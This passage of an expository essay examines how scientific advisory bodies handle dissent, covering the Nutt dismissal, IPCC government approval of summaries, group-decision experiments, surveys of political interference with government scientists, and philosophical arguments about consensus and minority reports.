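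Johnson had a point, because the chairman of an official council speaks with its authority even when he says he doesn't, and a minister needs to be able to talk to him frankly. Some scientists also thought Nutt was wrong on the substance. The psychiatrist Robin Murray believed that he played down the evidence linking cannabis with psychosis. But it is hard to imagine Johnson dismissing a chairman for a lecture praising the government's drug policy, although that would have mixed science and policy just as much. The dismissal suppressed no finding, since the council's advice was already public, but the other members could see that it punished dissent.

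Two members of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the chemist Les King and the pharmacist Marion Walker, resigned within days of Home Secretary Alan Johnson's dismissal of its chairman, David Nutt, in October 2009. Three more resigned on 10 November after a meeting with Johnson. Polly Taylor, a vet, resigned in March 2010 as the government was hurrying to ban the stimulant mephedrone. The law required the council to include a vet, so her resignation briefly threatened to delay the ban. Eric Carlin, who worked on drug prevention, resigned a few days later because he thought the council had rushed its advice on mephedrone under pressure from politicians and the press. Parliament removed the requirement for particular professions in 2011, so a single member's resignation could no longer threaten to delay a ban in this way.

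In January 2010 Nutt launched the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, with private money and several of the people who had resigned. It later became the charity Drug Science. That November Nutt, King and Lawrence Phillips published a new ranking in *The Lancet*, effectively a shadow report. Their panel scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm. Alcohol scored highest, with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin (55) and crack cocaine (54), while cannabis scored 20 and ecstasy 9.

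Alcohol got most of its points for harm to people other than the drinker, partly because so many people drink. Heroin and crack scored higher on harm to users, so newspaper reports that alcohol was more dangerous than heroin slightly misread the scores. The totals also depend on how much weight the panel gave each kind of harm, which is a value judgement. A European panel later produced a similar ranking, but it used the same method and Nutt was a co-author, so it adds little independent support. Few specialists would dispute the modest claim that the legal classes don't track harm very well, but the rankings can't settle whether a chairman may say so in public.

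### The principles of 2010

Scientists responded to the dismissal by asking for rules that would bind ministers. The charity Sense about Science led a group that submitted a draft, and the science minister, Lord Drayson, issued the government's own version for consultation in December 2009. The Campaign for Science & Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) called for a code of conduct for ministers on how to treat scientific advisers. In UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009), the Commons science committee wanted the principles included in the Ministerial Code, which prime ministers use to judge their colleagues' behaviour. The May 2010 edition of the Code included an instruction for ministers to have regard to the principles.

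Drayson's draft said that the government and its advisers should "work together to reach a shared position", which alarmed many scientists. Having to agree a position with ministers would leave advisers little room to dissent. Corbyn (2010), in *Don’t undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*, reported that the government dropped that sentence but kept another, which forbids either side to "undermine mutual trust". The government also made a smaller concession. The draft quoted in the British Ecological Society's *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published* said ministers should respect advisers' "professional status and expertise", and the final text added their academic freedom.

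The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government*, published on 24 March 2010, allows advisers to publish their research and speak to the media independently of the government. They may also make their advice public when it appears to conflict with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Ministers must not criticise or reject advice before it is published. This rule addressed a grievance about Gordon Brown, who had made his preference on cannabis known before the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs finished its 2008 review. A minister who is inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet the chair first, and the government should explain its decision publicly.

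Scientists' groups were divided over the trust clause, according to Times Higher Education's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists* (2010). The clause formally applies to both ministers and advisers, but only ministers can dismiss the other side. Johnson complained that he had lost confidence in Nutt, and a minister could make the same complaint under the clause without pointing to any scientific error. Complaints go to people who work for the government: the department's chief scientific adviser or, for serious complaints, the government's chief scientific adviser, joined by the science minister if a minister is complaining.

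### What the code allows now

The detailed rules are in the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils*. The government first issued a code in 2001, the year after the Phillips report, and revised it in 2007 and again in 2011 because of the Nutt affair, according to Research Professional News' *Government updates guidance for science advisory committees* (2011). Evan Harris, a former MP who had helped to write the 2010 principles, thought the code satisfactory but was still unhappy with the principles as published. The present version dates from 2021, with an update in March 2024, and reprints the principles as an annex. These are its main provisions on disagreement:

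| Paragraph | Provision |
|---|---|
| 3.3 | The chair ensures that the committee considers "unorthodox and contrary scientific views" |
| 3.4 | A member who thinks the methods lack rigour can go to the chair, then to a senior official, and may ask to have remaining concerns put on record |
| 6.7 | Members may speak to the media in a personal capacity but must not comment on the committee's operations, outputs or confidential discussions |
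| 6.13 | Committees should not seek unanimity at the cost of ignoring different views, and the report should reflect "any significant diversity of opinion" and the reasons for it |
| 6.16 | Minutes record differences of opinion without names |
| 6.17 | If a dispute with the department persists, the chair should be able to explain the advice and evidence publicly |
| 7.4 | Non-disclosure agreements are a last resort, and the secretariat publishes how many it has issued |

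Several provisions of the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* would have helped in the earlier cases. Under the code, a department should not make announcements on a committee's subject without clearance from the chair and members. Southwood could have used that power to insist on the second half of his conclusion. The paragraph on diversity of opinion would have entitled Busby and Bramhall to have their position and reasons recorded, though not in their own words, since an appendix of differing views is optional. Because negligent scientific advice can lead to civil liability, the code also calls for departments to have an indemnity in place from the day a member is appointed, which makes the legal argument against printing a dissent much weaker.

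The code partly supports Nutt, because the annex protects an adviser who makes advice public when it conflicts with policy. But his lecture discussed the council's advice on cannabis at length, which would breach paragraph 6.7 if he was speaking in a personal capacity, as he said he was. A chair normally speaks for the committee and so has more freedom than an ordinary member, who could not explain a dissent to a journalist without discussing an output. The code is guidance that departments should follow "where possible", and it provides no penalty for a minister who ignores it.

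None of these rules would stop a minister from choosing more agreeable members in the first place. In 2019 the criminologist Alex Stevens resigned from the drugs council over what he called political vetting. Ministers had rejected candidates whom the selection panel considered suitable. One was Niamh Eastwood, head of the drugs charity Release, whom they turned down after officials found her tweets criticising government policy. The principles cover only people who already advise the government, so they did not apply to Eastwood. Under the 2021 code, departments should choose the members who best match a description agreed beforehand, but the code doesn't rule out checking what candidates have said about ministers.

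## Climate reports approved line by line by governments, 1995–2026

British ministers can reject their advisers' conclusions, but under the 2010 principles they should wait until publication. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with which people often compare the UN's new AI panel, member governments go through the scientists' summary line by line before anyone else sees the final text.

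### Who writes and who approves

The IPCC assesses published literature and does no research of its own. Its three working groups cover climate science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments first agree on an outline. An elected bureau then picks the authors, largely from lists supplied by governments and observer organisations. Outside experts comment on the first draft of the chapters, and experts and governments comment on the second.

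The chapters run to more than 1,000 pages per working group and remain the authors' responsibility. Governments "accept" them as a whole, without debating the wording. The summary for policymakers is about 30 pages long, and far more people read it. Governments approve it line by line, which usually takes a week. Afterwards the authors may have to change the chapters to match the summary. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), these are the only substantive changes they may make at that stage.

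*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck, 2022) draws partly on direct observation of these sessions. Authors sit on the podium and judge whether a proposed wording still fits the chapters. Most government comments make the text clearer, and changing a statement against the authors' wishes would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But governments can also agree to delete a passage, so although authors can usually block false statements, they have much less power to prevent the removal of true ones. Feynman had needed his fame to make a threat much like the one IPCC authors used in 2014. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice that year, the philosopher John Broome and other authors threatened to resign, and the delegates soon became more cooperative.

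### The rule on differing views

Under the IPCC's governing principles (2013), governments must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific differences go in the report, and differences over policy or procedure go in the minutes of the session. The rule was in place by 1991, according to *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on the sessions.

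The rule protects governments because they approve the reports. Unlike a National Academies committee member, an author who disagrees with the other authors has no right to a separate statement. Under the procedures, lead authors are to identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support", but they decide which views qualify.

Governments rarely use the rule in summaries, according to Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking*. De Pryck found that they dislike being named there and usually ask for an entry in the minutes instead. Two exceptions come from a Bangkok session on the 2007 summary about limiting emissions, described in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 April* (2007). After a long argument about nuclear power, delegates settled on a sentence saying that it could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 16% in 2005. Austria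 objected that this ignored a recent decline, but the footnote records only that Austria "could not agree". Tuvalu objected to a claim that forest projects could cut emissions at low cost. Its footnote quotes the underlying chapter, which says that costs rise significantly once the value of the land is taken into account.

Other disagreements in Bangkok don't appear in the summary. China and India, for example, persuaded the meeting to drop a statement that developing countries had more than half of the potential for cutting emissions from buildings. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then added a statement to the minutes that approval didn't mean it endorsed all the findings.

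### The sea-level estimate of 2007

A more consequential disagreement, about how far the sea would rise, came from scientists rather than governments. The 2007 report on climate science projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. This included the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers and slow changes in the ice sheets, but left out any future acceleration of the ice flowing off Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Scientists had seen glaciers speed up after an Antarctic ice shelf collapsed in 2002, but the models of the time couldn't reproduce this.

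The IPCC's 2007 report disclosed that its sea-level projections omitted faster ice flow. It said this might add 10 to 20 cm to the upper figures, which would bring the top of the range to about 70 or 80 cm, and that it couldn't rule out more. But the table gave the top of the range as 59 cm, compared with 88 cm in the IPCC's 2001 report, so a hurried reader would have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

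That September, *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and two colleagues, 2007) argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton scientist, was himself a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum. In the extracts that Grist printed, he and his colleagues noted that the 2007 summary didn't mention the West Antarctic ice sheet at all, though it holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. They presumed that the summary's authors had been unable to agree on it. The critics said the authors could have extrapolated from observations or asked specialists for their individual estimates. They added that, until the ozone hole appeared, assessments of the ozone layer had made a similar mistake by playing down chemical reactions missing from the models.

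Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group, replied with four other authors in January 2008. According to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), they called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk. Their reply has considerable merit. The report had stated that scientists understood ice flow too poorly to give an upper limit. The 2001 range had also left out rapid changes in West Antarctica, and it would have been much closer to the 2007 range if its authors had treated the other uncertainties as the 2007 report did.

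Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed people involved and concluded in 2012 that the authors had become less sure about West Antarctica partly because of new observations and partly because of how the IPCC had chosen and grouped authors. Readers of the 2007 report learned that knowledge was limited, but not what individual authors thought or how much they disagreed. This is a milder case of masked disagreement than the 1956 genetics panel, which had individual estimates and left out three.

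Later reports included more of the ice:

| Report | Rise by | Range across scenarios | Rapid ice-sheet changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2100 | 9–88 cm | Left out for West Antarctica |
| 2007 | 2090s | 18–59 cm | Left out, with a caveat in the text |
| 2013 | 2100 | 28–98 cm | Included, except a collapse of parts of Antarctica |
| 2021 | 2100 | 28–101 cm | Included, with a separate figure of nearly 2 metres for poorly understood processes |

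The scenarios and starting dates changed between reports, so the rows are only roughly comparable. A fairer comparison uses a single scenario with middling emissions, for which the IPCC projected 21 to 48 cm of sea level rise in 2007 and 42 to 80 cm in 2013. The later projection had a slightly later end date, but it was higher mainly because scientists could model land ice better.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues were therefore right that 59 cm was a poor guide to the upper end of possible sea-level rise. The more extreme possibilities remain untested. The NASA climatologist James Hansen also blamed excessive caution for the low estimate. Hansen (2007) gave an example in which ice loss doubles every decade and the sea rises by about 5 metres this century, more than twice the 2021 report's high figure.

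The critics' suggestion of asking specialists individually also proved practical. *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013) describes a survey in which 90 specialists typically gave a likely range of 70 to 120 cm by 2100 for high emissions, compared with the IPCC's 52 to 98 cm. These opinions can't show that the IPCC was wrong, but a coastal planner could learn from them that many specialists expected a greater rise than the IPCC did.

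### The attribution chapter of 1995

The IPCC's second report had caused a fiercer argument about editing. In November 1995 governments met in Madrid to approve its summary on climate science. Benjamin Santer, of the Livermore laboratory where Gofman and Tamplin had worked, was the lead author of the chapter on whether people had caused the warming so far. The delegates agreed, over objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate", and Santer then revised his chapter.

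The following June, the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences who had not worked on the report, attacked the revision in the *Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that more than 15 sections had been changed or deleted after scientists had accepted the text, and that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. One deleted sentence said that no study had positively attributed any of the observed climate change to human causes.

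Santer and some 40 other scientists replied that he had made the changes in response to written comments from governments and reviewers and to the discussion in Madrid, as the IPCC expected him to. He had also cut a closing summary because the other chapters didn't have one. The published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

Seitz had complained about how Santer edited the chapter. Later science doesn't settle that dispute, although later reports strongly confirmed the human influence and the IPCC called it unequivocal in 2021. Reviewers and governments had asked for the changes, and the evidence did not support the charge of corruption. Seitz did have a smaller, valid point about openness, because the rules of the time included little about edits after a session and readers couldn't easily see what Santer had changed. The IPCC adopted new procedures in 1999, and authors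 must now list such changes in writing.

### Landsea's resignation

Christopher Landsea, a hurricane specialist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, had agreed to contribute material on Atlantic hurricanes to a chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report. In October 2004, after four hurricanes had hit Florida in one season, Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of the chapter, spoke at a press conference that linked global warming to more intense hurricane activity. Landsea knew of no published research that found such a link in the storm record. He complained to the IPCC's leaders, who replied that Trenberth had spoken as an individual. In January 2005 Landsea resigned in an open letter, calling the process "motivated by pre-conceived agendas".

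Trenberth argued in his defence that warmer seas and moister air affect the intensity and rainfall of storms, and that he hadn't blamed warming for the number of hurricanes. In 2007 the IPCC judged it more likely than not that people had contributed to an increase in intense storms. In 2013 it lowered this to "low confidence", which was close to Landsea's position. By 2021 it thought the share of storms reaching the higher categories had probably risen over four decades, and it was confident that warming made their rain heavier.

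Landsea was right about the state of the evidence in 2004, and Trenberth seems to have been right about the direction. Landsea's accusation about agendas is harder to test. But a lead author who announces a view on a disputed question before the assessment is written gives contributors reason to doubt they will get a fair hearing. The IPCC's leaders dismissed this concern too easily.

### The review of 2010

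The IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date had no scientific basis, and the authors hadn't dealt properly with reviewers' doubts about the passage. The IPCC sought outside review only after this embarrassment, when in 2010 its chairman and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton, chaired the committee, which reported that August.

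The committee wanted lead authors to document that they had considered a range of scientific views. It also wanted review editors, who check how authors respond to comments, to use their full authority to ensure that genuine controversies appeared in the report. It asked governments to send written comments before approval sessions so that less would depend on argument during the sessions. The committee also called for a conflict-of-interest policy, but it did not propose giving authors the right to print a signed dissent.

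Hicks and Ward (2013) write that the review led to changes in the IPCC's procedures, some of which the IPCC (2011) adopted at a session in Kampala. Under the amended procedures, authors and review editors must consider the range of views, and it is important to describe controversial ones that bear on the policy debate. The Shapiro committee had asked for more, that authors document that they had considered the range of views. But the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses once a report is finished, so a determined reader can find an objection and see why the authors rejected it. The advice on written comments made less difference, since governments had already sent about 1,500 before the Bangkok session in 2007.

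### Two economists in 2014

Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, was a coordinating lead author of a chapter in the 2014 report on the effects of climate change. He left the team drafting the summary and said publicly that March that the text had become "alarmist". He thought an earlier draft had rightly stressed that people could manage many of the risks through adaptation and economic development. Other authors denied that the summary was alarmist and pointed out that it also covered adaptation.

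A complaint about tone is hard to test, but the evidence on economic losses went against Tol. Bob Ward, co-author of the 2013 account of the IPCC's procedures, found errors in the data behind Tol's claim that moderate warming might bring net benefits. Tol had entered some losses as gains. A journal printed a correction to his earlier paper in 2014, and the IPCC corrected the related passage in his chapter. In 2022, IPCC authors noted that some newer estimates of economic damage were higher than those from 2014, though the estimates varied too much to give a reliable range.

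Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and a coordinating lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, attended the April 2014 session in Berlin on the IPCC's summary about limiting emissions. Representatives of 107 countries were there, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Stavins wrote afterwards that they had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation, because each government rejected anything that might weaken its position in the negotiations on a new climate treaty. He suggested that the result was a summary *by* policymakers. He didn't accuse the IPCC's scientists or staff of misconduct, and he recommended the full chapter, which the governments had not changed.

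His account is well supported. De Pryck gives two examples from the same session, a passage on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked and a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income. Written comments quoted in *The Politics of Approval* also show what governments wanted beforehand. In one, a government asked the authors to delete a phrase saying that the protocol didn't directly regulate developing countries' emissions, which had grown rapidly. Developed countries wanted more emphasis on present and future emissions than on past ones.

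Chris Field and Vicente Barros, who led another of the working groups, defended line-by-line approval in 2015 on the grounds that governments find it harder to dispute a summary they have approved. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't answer Stavins, because a government's agreement is worth less if it has first removed the findings it might have disputed. The Berlin deletions resemble suppression because the motive was diplomatic, but they don't meet the full definition because the findings stayed in the published chapter.

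Governments have continued to apply pressure since. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, in March 2023 China opposed a footnote about the 60% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2035 needed for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but accepted the figure in a table. At a session in late 2025, governments again failed to agree on when the next reports should appear (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Many wanted them in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to examine the drafts. The governments agreed only on a measure that let work continue in 2026.

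### Do assessments understate change?

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They thought that scientists value restraint and fear being embarrassed by a false alarm more than by an underestimate, so their predictions come out too mild. Their main examples included sea level and the ozone hole.

Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2007 critique or the 2012 study that followed it, so their paper isn't independent support for the critique. The predictions they examined also weren't a random sample. Temperature is the most obvious counterexample. In 1990 the IPCC expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions went unchecked, and the world has warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade since. Much of the gap arose because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the IPCC had assumed,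 but the prediction still wasn't an underestimate. The Himalayan date was far too early, and the 2007 judgement on hurricanes was stronger than the one that replaced it. Some critics, including the five scientists who wrote a climate report for the US Department of Energy in 2025, think exaggeration is the usual error.

The argument that these reports understate climate risk is strongest when authors leave out a process because they can't agree on how to model it. Faster ice flow could only have raised the 2007 report's sea-level range, so leaving it out made the estimate too low. Omitting a process that slows warming would make estimates of warming too high. A general preference for caution is harder to demonstrate, because caution can mean either avoiding high estimates or making sure to warn about them.

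## What experiments, surveys and philosophers say about dissent on panels

The dissenters whom historians write about aren't a random sample either. Radford and Feynman are remembered partly because later events bore them out, and hardly anyone writes about a panel member who warned of a danger that turned out not to exist. Someone who reads only about famous cases will therefore greatly overestimate how often dissenters are right.

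### Why famous dissenters are usually right

Suppose scientists have dissented from official assessments 1,000 times and were right 50 times. Suppose also that people remember 40 of the 50 dissents that were right (80%) and 19 of the 950 that were wrong (2%). Then about two thirds of the remembered dissents (40 of 59) were right, although only 5% of all dissents were.

All these numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend much on the 5%. The table keeps the same rates of remembering and varies how often dissenters are right.

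| Right among all dissenters | Right among those remembered |
|---|---|
| 1% | 29% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

A historian who found that nine in ten famous dissenters had been right could hardly tell whether the true figure was 20% or 50%.

Dissenters are sometimes remembered for reasons other than being right. Chris Busby is well known because he campaigned, although his main claim was almost certainly wrong. Some dissenters who were right are unknown because their agencies filed the memo and nobody asked for it. A fair estimate of how often dissenters are right would need a list compiled without regard to how things turned out, such as every separate statement that the National Academies printed over several decades. The 1980 radiation report, a tiny example of such a list, printed two dissents before anyone could know which would hold up, and one did.

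Dissents would still be worth reading even if few of them were right. If one in twenty is right that an estimate of deaths is badly wrong, reading 5,000 words is a small effort to guard against such an error.

### When only one member knows something

Experimenters can count every group, including those that would otherwise be forgotten. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with no overlap between members. These groups still knew all eight good points between them, and the experimenters had warned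 the students that their information might differ.

When all members had read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A, the right answer. When the information was split among members, 18% of 38 groups did. All seven of those groups happened to include at least two members who already favoured A, and discussion didn't lead any other group to choose it. In the version designed to make B look good, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

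Stasser and Titus offered two explanations. People tend to argue for what they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each member in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact known to only one comes up 30%. Psychologists now call this kind of problem a hidden profile, and several other teams have found the same failure.

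Stasser and Titus also expected groups to do better if their members started out divided between B and C, but these groups did no better. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues pointed out that the experiment may have produced too little disagreement to test this, because members' preferences matched the planned pattern in at most 15 of its 57 groups. In their own experiment, students first read about four candidates for a job as an airline pilot and stated a preference. The experimenters waited until then to put them into groups of three, so that they could decide which groups would disagree.

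| Members' views before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One unanimous group compared preferences, saw that they matched and finished without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

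The most interesting result, that disagreement helps even when everybody is wrong, is also the least certain. If one more of the 28 unanimous groups had chosen correctly, the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant. The benefit of having one member who is right is much better established. It is also surprisingly large, given that this member had no more information than the others and couldn't prove the case alone. People who appoint a panel don't know in advance who is right, but a wider range of views makes it more likely that at least one member is right.

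### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Disagreement takes time and can make people dislike each other. Some organisations try to avoid this by appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the group favours.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that asking someone to object works. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes her first test, begun in 1998. Each participant sat behind a partition and used a computer to discuss compensation for an injury with three other people, whose messages the experimenters had written in advance. In some groups, one of the three argued for a much higher payment. Participants who thought this person meant it came up with more ideas and considered both sides. Those who knew that the experimenter had asked for the objection mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

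A second study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. An accomplice typed the same objections each time. When she played devil's advocate, participants knew that she agreed with what she was arguing, knew that she disagreed with it, or had no sign of her real view. Participants listed more and better solutions to a management problem after reading the real dissenter's objections than after reading those of any devil's advocate, even the one known to agree with what she was arguing. Nemeth's explanation is that people know they can't persuade someone who is playing a part, so they take the argument less seriously.

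These studies measured thoughts and solutions, not whether anyone reached a correct decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite two reviews, from 1990 and 1996, which found that devil's advocates improve group decisions. The findings are compatible if an appointed critic is better than none but worse than a genuine dissenter. This fits an experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey with 201 employees and managers, in which real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option.

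### How far this applies to expert panels

Most of the participants were students who worked on an invented problem for course credit or a few euros, and they risked nothing by disagreeing. Expert panels have months, written drafts and often outside reviewers, which should bring out more facts than a half-hour conversation. But panel members also have to worry about their reputations, funders and colleagues, which should lead them to share fewer facts.

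A bigger difference is that hidden-profile experiments have a right answer, which the group can find by sharing what its members know. They are a fair model of a panel on which only one engineer has seen eroded seals. They fit the 1980 radiation committee poorly, because its members had the same figures on the bomb survivors, and more sharing wouldn't have settled their disagreement about which curve to draw through those figures.

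The experiments also concern disagreement that members express before the group decides. They are a good reason to appoint people who disagree and to hear them early, but they don't test whether printing a dissent helps readers. The 1956 genetics panel had plenty of disagreement in its meetings and hid much of it from the public. Britain's committee on internal emitters was designed to include disagreement, and two of its members wrote a rival report.

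### What government scientists report

None of the students had an employer who might object to what they said. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, began surveying federal scientists about this kind of pressure in 2005. In 2013 the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union that represents federal scientists, commissioned a similar survey, published as *The Big Chill*. Both surveys asked whether anyone had told or asked the scientists to exclude or alter technical information in a government document for non-scientific reasons.

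| Survey | Invited | Replied | Answered yes | Minimum among all invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Fish and Wildlife Service, 2005 | about 1,400 | 414 (30%) | 20% | 6% |
| US Food and Drug Administration, 2006 | about 5,900 | 997 (17%) | 18% | 3% |
| Canadian federal scientists, 2013 | 15,398 | 4,069 (26%) | 24% | 6% |

The last column shows what the figures would be if nobody who ignored the survey would have answered yes. If all of them would have, the Canadian figure would be 80% instead of 6%. The true figure is presumably much nearer 6%, because people with a grievance have more reason to fill in a questionnaire, especially one from a union or an advocacy group. But the Fish and Wildlife Service told its staff not to answer, even in their own time, which may have put off some of the people with the most to report. Even the minimum for Canada means that almost 1,000 scientists reported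 such a request, though some of them may have mistaken an ordinary edit for interference.

Other survey results are harder to interpret. When the Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed the Environmental Protection Agency in 2007, 60% of respondents reported at least one incident of political interference in five years, but the list of possible incidents was long and the response rate was 29%. In 2018 the group wrote to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies. About 7% replied, so the survey's percentages are weak evidence about the rest.

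Comparisons within or between similar surveys are more informative, since the same kind of person probably replies each time. In 2013, 90% of the Canadian respondents felt they couldn't speak freely to the media about their work. A new government relaxed the rules in late 2015, and 53% felt that way when the union asked again in 2017. This is decent evidence that the earlier rules had kept scientists quiet, even if neither percentage is accurate for the whole workforce.

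Don Driscoll and colleagues published an Australian survey of ecologists in 2020 as *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences*. Among the 220 respondents, 34% of government scientists and 30% of those in industry reported undue interference by an employer, compared with 5% of those at universities. The survey was open to any ecologist who came across it, so it has no meaningful response rate. Self-selection can't easily explain so large a gap between government and university scientists, though, unless aggrieved government scientists were much keener to reply than aggrieved academics. Employers had restricted internal communications about as often as contact with the media, which matters for official assessments because a panel can't consider a finding that never left the scientist's department.

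In April 2022, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on complaints of political interference in science at four health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agencies knew of no formal internal complaints between 2010 and 2021. But in interviews and through a confidential hotline, employees told the GAO about incidents they had never reported. Some feared retaliation, some didn't know how to report an incident, and some assumed their leaders already knew. None of the agencies had a procedure for such complaints. The interviews can't show how common interference was, but they show that a lack of formal complaints is poor evidence that it didn't happen.

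### Whether a panel should try to agree

Philosophers have debated what a panel should tell the public when its members disagree, a question the experiments leave open. The 1956 genetics panel apparently feared that open disagreement weakens experts' authority, and some evidence supports that concern. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, cites research by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen, who found that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy.

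Beatty and Moore (2010) argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* that a group of scientists doesn't need to be unanimous to have authority. They say that demanding unanimity damages the discussion and makes it harder for the public to see how it went. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation, which improves when there is a minority that the others can't simply dismiss. They still want a kind of consensus, which they call "deliberative acceptance". It draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea that people can jointly accept a statement as their group's position without each of them believing it. The members let a conclusion stand as the panel's because they had a proper chance to argue about it, and the panel reports accurately how far they agree.

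On this view, a panel should seek agreement that it has argued fairly and on what it will say as a group, without requiring every member to be convinced. This also helps outsiders check whether the process was fair, since a dissenter who says it was is a more credible witness than the chairman. The 1980 radiation report would do badly on this test because its chairman objected to the way a small group had rewritten it. Aklin and Urpelainen's finding is still a drawback of openness, but if the experts do disagree, a public that becomes less confident may be better informed.

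Dang goes further and recommends that scientific groups publish a minority report beside the majority's when they can't reach consensus. Her model is the US Supreme Court, where, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote, a good dissent makes the justice writing for the majority improve the draft. Dang also describes a programme at the National Institutes of Health that allowed minority reports on disputed medical questions. Between 1977 and 2013 it issued more than 160 consensus reports and only three minority reports. This suggests that allowing minority reports needn't produce many of them, though it doesn't show how many members disagreed and kept quiet.

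Companies or campaigners could use a minority report to cast doubt on a majority's sound findings. Dang takes this risk seriously and proposes that both reports be signed, so that readers can look into who the dissenters are. Britain's code for advisory committees would usually prevent this, because it leaves dissenters unnamed unless they ask to be named. Dang concedes that signatures may not be enough in a field that special interests have already captured.

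### Whether anyone can identify harmful dissent

Tobacco companies paid for research that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer, and oil companies helped fund efforts to cast doubt on climate change. Dissent of this kind can slow science as well as delay laws. Paetkau (2024) explains in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science* that scientists lose research time answering objections, and that some avoid a subject because of bad-faith attacks.

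Biddle and Leuschner (2015) tried to say which dissent is harmful in this way. Their test, in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, uses the idea of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. How much evidence someone should demand depends partly on what each mistake would cost. Dissent from a claim is harmful, on their account, if four conditions all hold:

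- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- It accepts more risk to the public in order to spare producers the cost of unnecessary regulation.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Tobacco research fits Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions well. Harald Rossi is a harder case. He dissented from the 1980 radiation report because he thought its risk estimates were too high. If regulators had wrongly believed him, patients and workers would have suffered, while hospitals and nuclear companies would have saved money. He hadn't adjusted his graph for age, which a hostile colleague could have called a breach of standards. On a strict reading, he comes close to meeting all four conditions, yet he was a respected physicist making an honest argument in a few pages. Busby's dissent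 doesn't meet them, because he wanted more protection for the public. Biddle and Leuschner offered only sufficient conditions, so their test can miss harmful cases without being wrong. But a panel that used it would be stricter with dissenters who think a danger is overestimated than with those who exaggerate it.

Other philosophers have criticized the conditions themselves. Le Bihan and Amadi (2016) argue in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* that dissent can harm science even without a political or commercial agenda or severe consequences for society, and that neither factor alone makes dissent harmful. They think these factors only make the harm easier to bring about.

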